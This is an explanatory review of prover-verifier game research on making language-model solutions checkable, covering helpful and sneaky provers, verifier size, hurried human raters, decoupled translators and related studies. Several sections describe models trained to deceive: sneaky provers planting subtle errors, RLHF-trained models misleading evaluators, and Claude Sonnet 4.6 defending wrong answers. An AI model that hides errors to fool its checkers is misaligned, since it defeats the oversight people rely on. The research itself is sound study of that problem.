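Both models restarted from their original weights each round, so only the verifier's examples changed. A trick that worked in one round appeared among those examples in the next.

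The prover's reward depended on *V*′, the amount by which a solution's score exceeded the average for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong.

| Verifier's score | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average by *V*′ | *V*′ | −*V*′ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

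A sneaky prover gets a reward of 0.8 for a wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average, and −0.8 for an equally convincing correct one. A prover in either role gets −1 for an unconvincing solution, even if the solution fits the role.

This last rule departs from the theory. Kirchner and colleagues proved their version of the result for a verifier that commits first, assuming that every solution that fits the prover's role gets a higher reward than every one that doesn't. They also tried a reward that satisfies this assumption, giving the verifier's score to solutions that fit and −2 to the rest, but training went worse. The researchers suspect that the sneaky prover quickly settled into writing wrong solutions in a distinctive style, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the mistakes.

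They found some support for this by training a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. With the reward in the table, the model could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. With the alternative reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart.

### How small the verifier can be

In the main experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Training went similarly at ratios up to about a sixtieth. At one ten-thousandth, the helpful prover produced repetitive nonsense, probably because the verifier was too weak to check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool in later rounds. This may be because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes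 of a verifier similar to itself.

Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The team trained new sneaky provers against finished verifiers, using three rewards. After the first round, none of these provers found a reliable trick within 8,000 training steps against a verifier one hundredth the prover's size. Against a verifier one thousandth the prover's size, two of the three still succeeded until the fifth round.

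### Forty-five seconds to check a solution

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model were also clear to people by giving raters 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. The raters couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator and were told they might not have time to read everything. In the main test, 75 raters gave 15,983 judgments.

For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also reports on a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. By about 8,000 training steps, many reached the maximum length and the prover's accuracy dropped sharply. Raters took longer to check these solutions than the original model's and made nearly twice as many errors.

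Length alone could explain part of this. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 180 words in 45 seconds, with no time left to check the arithmetic. The time limit makes it hard to tell whether raters failed because a solution was confusing or because they never reached the mistake.

The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds of training, and by the end raters judged them as well as they judged the original model's. These solutions weren't always short. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father, whose age is the answer, is five times as old as Shawna. The original model answered in about 20 words, while the helpful prover used about 90 after the first round of training and about 75 after the fifth. The extra words restated the facts behind each multiplication, which lets a checker follow the solution without looking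 back at the problem.

This clarity came with a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives figures of about 60 per cent of problems solved for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other. A designer could instead stop correctness training early, before the solutions become unreadable, but Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

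### What hurried raters make of sneaky solutions

Sneaky solutions also became subtler as training proceeded. In one early example, the prover added 45 and 90 to get 110 and multiplied 3 by 60 to get 150. In a later example, two flatmates were splitting the price of paint for 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon covered 400 square feet. The prover divided 1,150 by 400, wrote 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounded up to four gallons. The remaining steps followed correctly from that error and gave each flatmate's share as $100 instead of $75.

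When GPT-4 rated solutions piece by piece, the average piece became more valid over the rounds, but the worst piece stayed bad. A single mistake is especially hard to catch under a time limit. A rater who can check five randomly chosen steps out of ten will miss a single wrong step half the time, but if four steps are wrong, the rater will miss all of them only 2 per cent of the time.

Raters became less accurate on sneaky solutions from later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study with only ten raters and a one-minute limit. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could have caused the decline, or practice could have hidden a larger one. The main test included no sneaky solutions, so its wrong solutions were not written to deceive. The evidence that training helps hurried people judge ordinary solutions is therefore much stronger than the evidence about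 how well they judge deceptive ones.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its working into a clear proof. In February 2026, Kim and Lee tested this idea, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They trained a solver for correctness and froze it. A translator then rewrote each solution in one of two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, and the sneaky translator, which also saw the correct answer, had to argue for a different answer.

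Their theorem again assumes that the verifier commits first. Under this assumption, an outcome is stable exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every correct answer the translator presents, and no text can make the verifier accept a wrong one. If the solver is wrong, the translator should pass on the wrong answer and the verifier should reject it.

Kim and Lee changed the training reward so that, when the solver was wrong, a faithful translation lost reward for being more convincing than average. This left the translator with no incentive to make mistakes look good. Applying this rule requires knowing the correct answers, as does training the verifier in both versions of the game.

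The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. Kim and Lee also trained an ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models and tested all of them on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
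| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the system recovered nearly all of the 34.7 points that the ordinary game lost. That loss may be unusually large. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score.

Keeping the accuracy is the easier half of the task, since a translator could do it by copying the solver's text. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better organised, but a sample from the eighth round shows that a short solution can omit a necessary step. The problem was to find the total number of books a library lent over two days, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The faithful translator calculated 126 books for today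 and then wrote "Answer: 168", without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. A reader who checked only the written steps would find no error in either solution, and the wrong answer would seem to follow more directly.

### Long reasoning and weak readers

Later research also suggests that a weak reader may need more text. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. They used about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and averaged the results over many cut-off points.

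| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weak models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Longer reasoning tended to be more helpful (correlation 0.68). The models' ranking stayed broadly similar after the researchers adjusted for length, so content mattered too. In mathematics, a small model was also better at spotting high-ranking models' faulty reasoning. On graduate science questions, no such advantage remained after adjusting for length, perhaps because the small model lacked the necessary facts.

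A person with 45 seconds might rank these models very differently. OpenReasoning-32B used an average of 5,716 tokens, or roughly 4,300 words, which would take about 18 minutes to read. Gemma-3-12B's average of 686 tokens would take about two minutes. Training against a small verifier doesn't directly reward the prover for being brief, because the verifier reads the whole solution however long it is. If people will have little time, the reward needs a separate limit on length that still leaves room for the steps they need to check.

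A larger verifier doesn't always help either. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers, with no adversarial solvers. One verifier with 72 billion parameters rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. On hard mathematics problems, the verifiers' balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65 per cent even as their own problem-solving ability increased.

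*Hard2Verify* (2025) presents a more optimistic view of small verifiers. Three leading models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures. The result therefore shows that the models did better than they would have by approving every step, and the experiment didn't test verifiers weaker than the solver.

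### From the trained verifier to a person

The case for training against a small verifier is that a person should be able to check whatever a weak model can check, but the theorems guarantee only that one particular verifier can't be fooled. A person may have different blind spots. For example, a verifier that redoes the division would reject the paint solution, but a hurried reader might accept it. People are safe if they see only solutions that a sound verifier has accepted, but then they are relying on the verifier's verdict rather than their own reading.

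Kirchner and colleagues' experiment with human raters shows that clarity can carry over from a small model to people, at least in school mathematics, but deception can too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people checking a program typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's programs were correct hardly more often, but people approved 14.3 percentage points more of them. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent, even though they had ten minutes and could run the code.

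On story questions, evaluators had three minutes and access to the story. The reward came from a model of human judgments made without a time limit. After training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent, so training on judgments made without a time limit did not protect evaluators who had one. Neither experiment used a sneaky role or retrained the reward model on its mistakes, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifier. But both show that a model can learn to exploit weaknesses that people share with the system that trains it.

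Retraining a verifier helps against a stronger deceiver, but only up to a point. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), an automated search repeatedly altered programs to raise the scores a verifier gave them. Against a fixed, learned verifier, the search found a lasting exploit within about 15 steps, and the programs' true score stayed at 0.178. When the verifier was retrained on true results in each round, the true score reached 0.297. With a checker that couldn't be fooled, it reached 0.869. The retrained verifier learned to give lower scores to the kinds of program the search produced, but it was still too simple to judge them well.

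The guarantee in Kirchner and colleagues' game covers only sneaky provers from the same model family as the helpful prover, and their tests cover only attacks of limited length. A sneaky prover from a stronger family, or one with more training, could find solutions the verifier has never seen.

A verifier faces a much easier test when the deceiver has not been trained against it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the correct answers to graduate science questions and argued for wrong ones in exchanges of up to 12 rounds. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. When Sonnet also knew that its questioner was a smaller model and had instructions to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, though the difference could be due to chance. Sonnet had not been trained against Haiku, so it could not learn which falsehoods Haiku would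 reliably accept.
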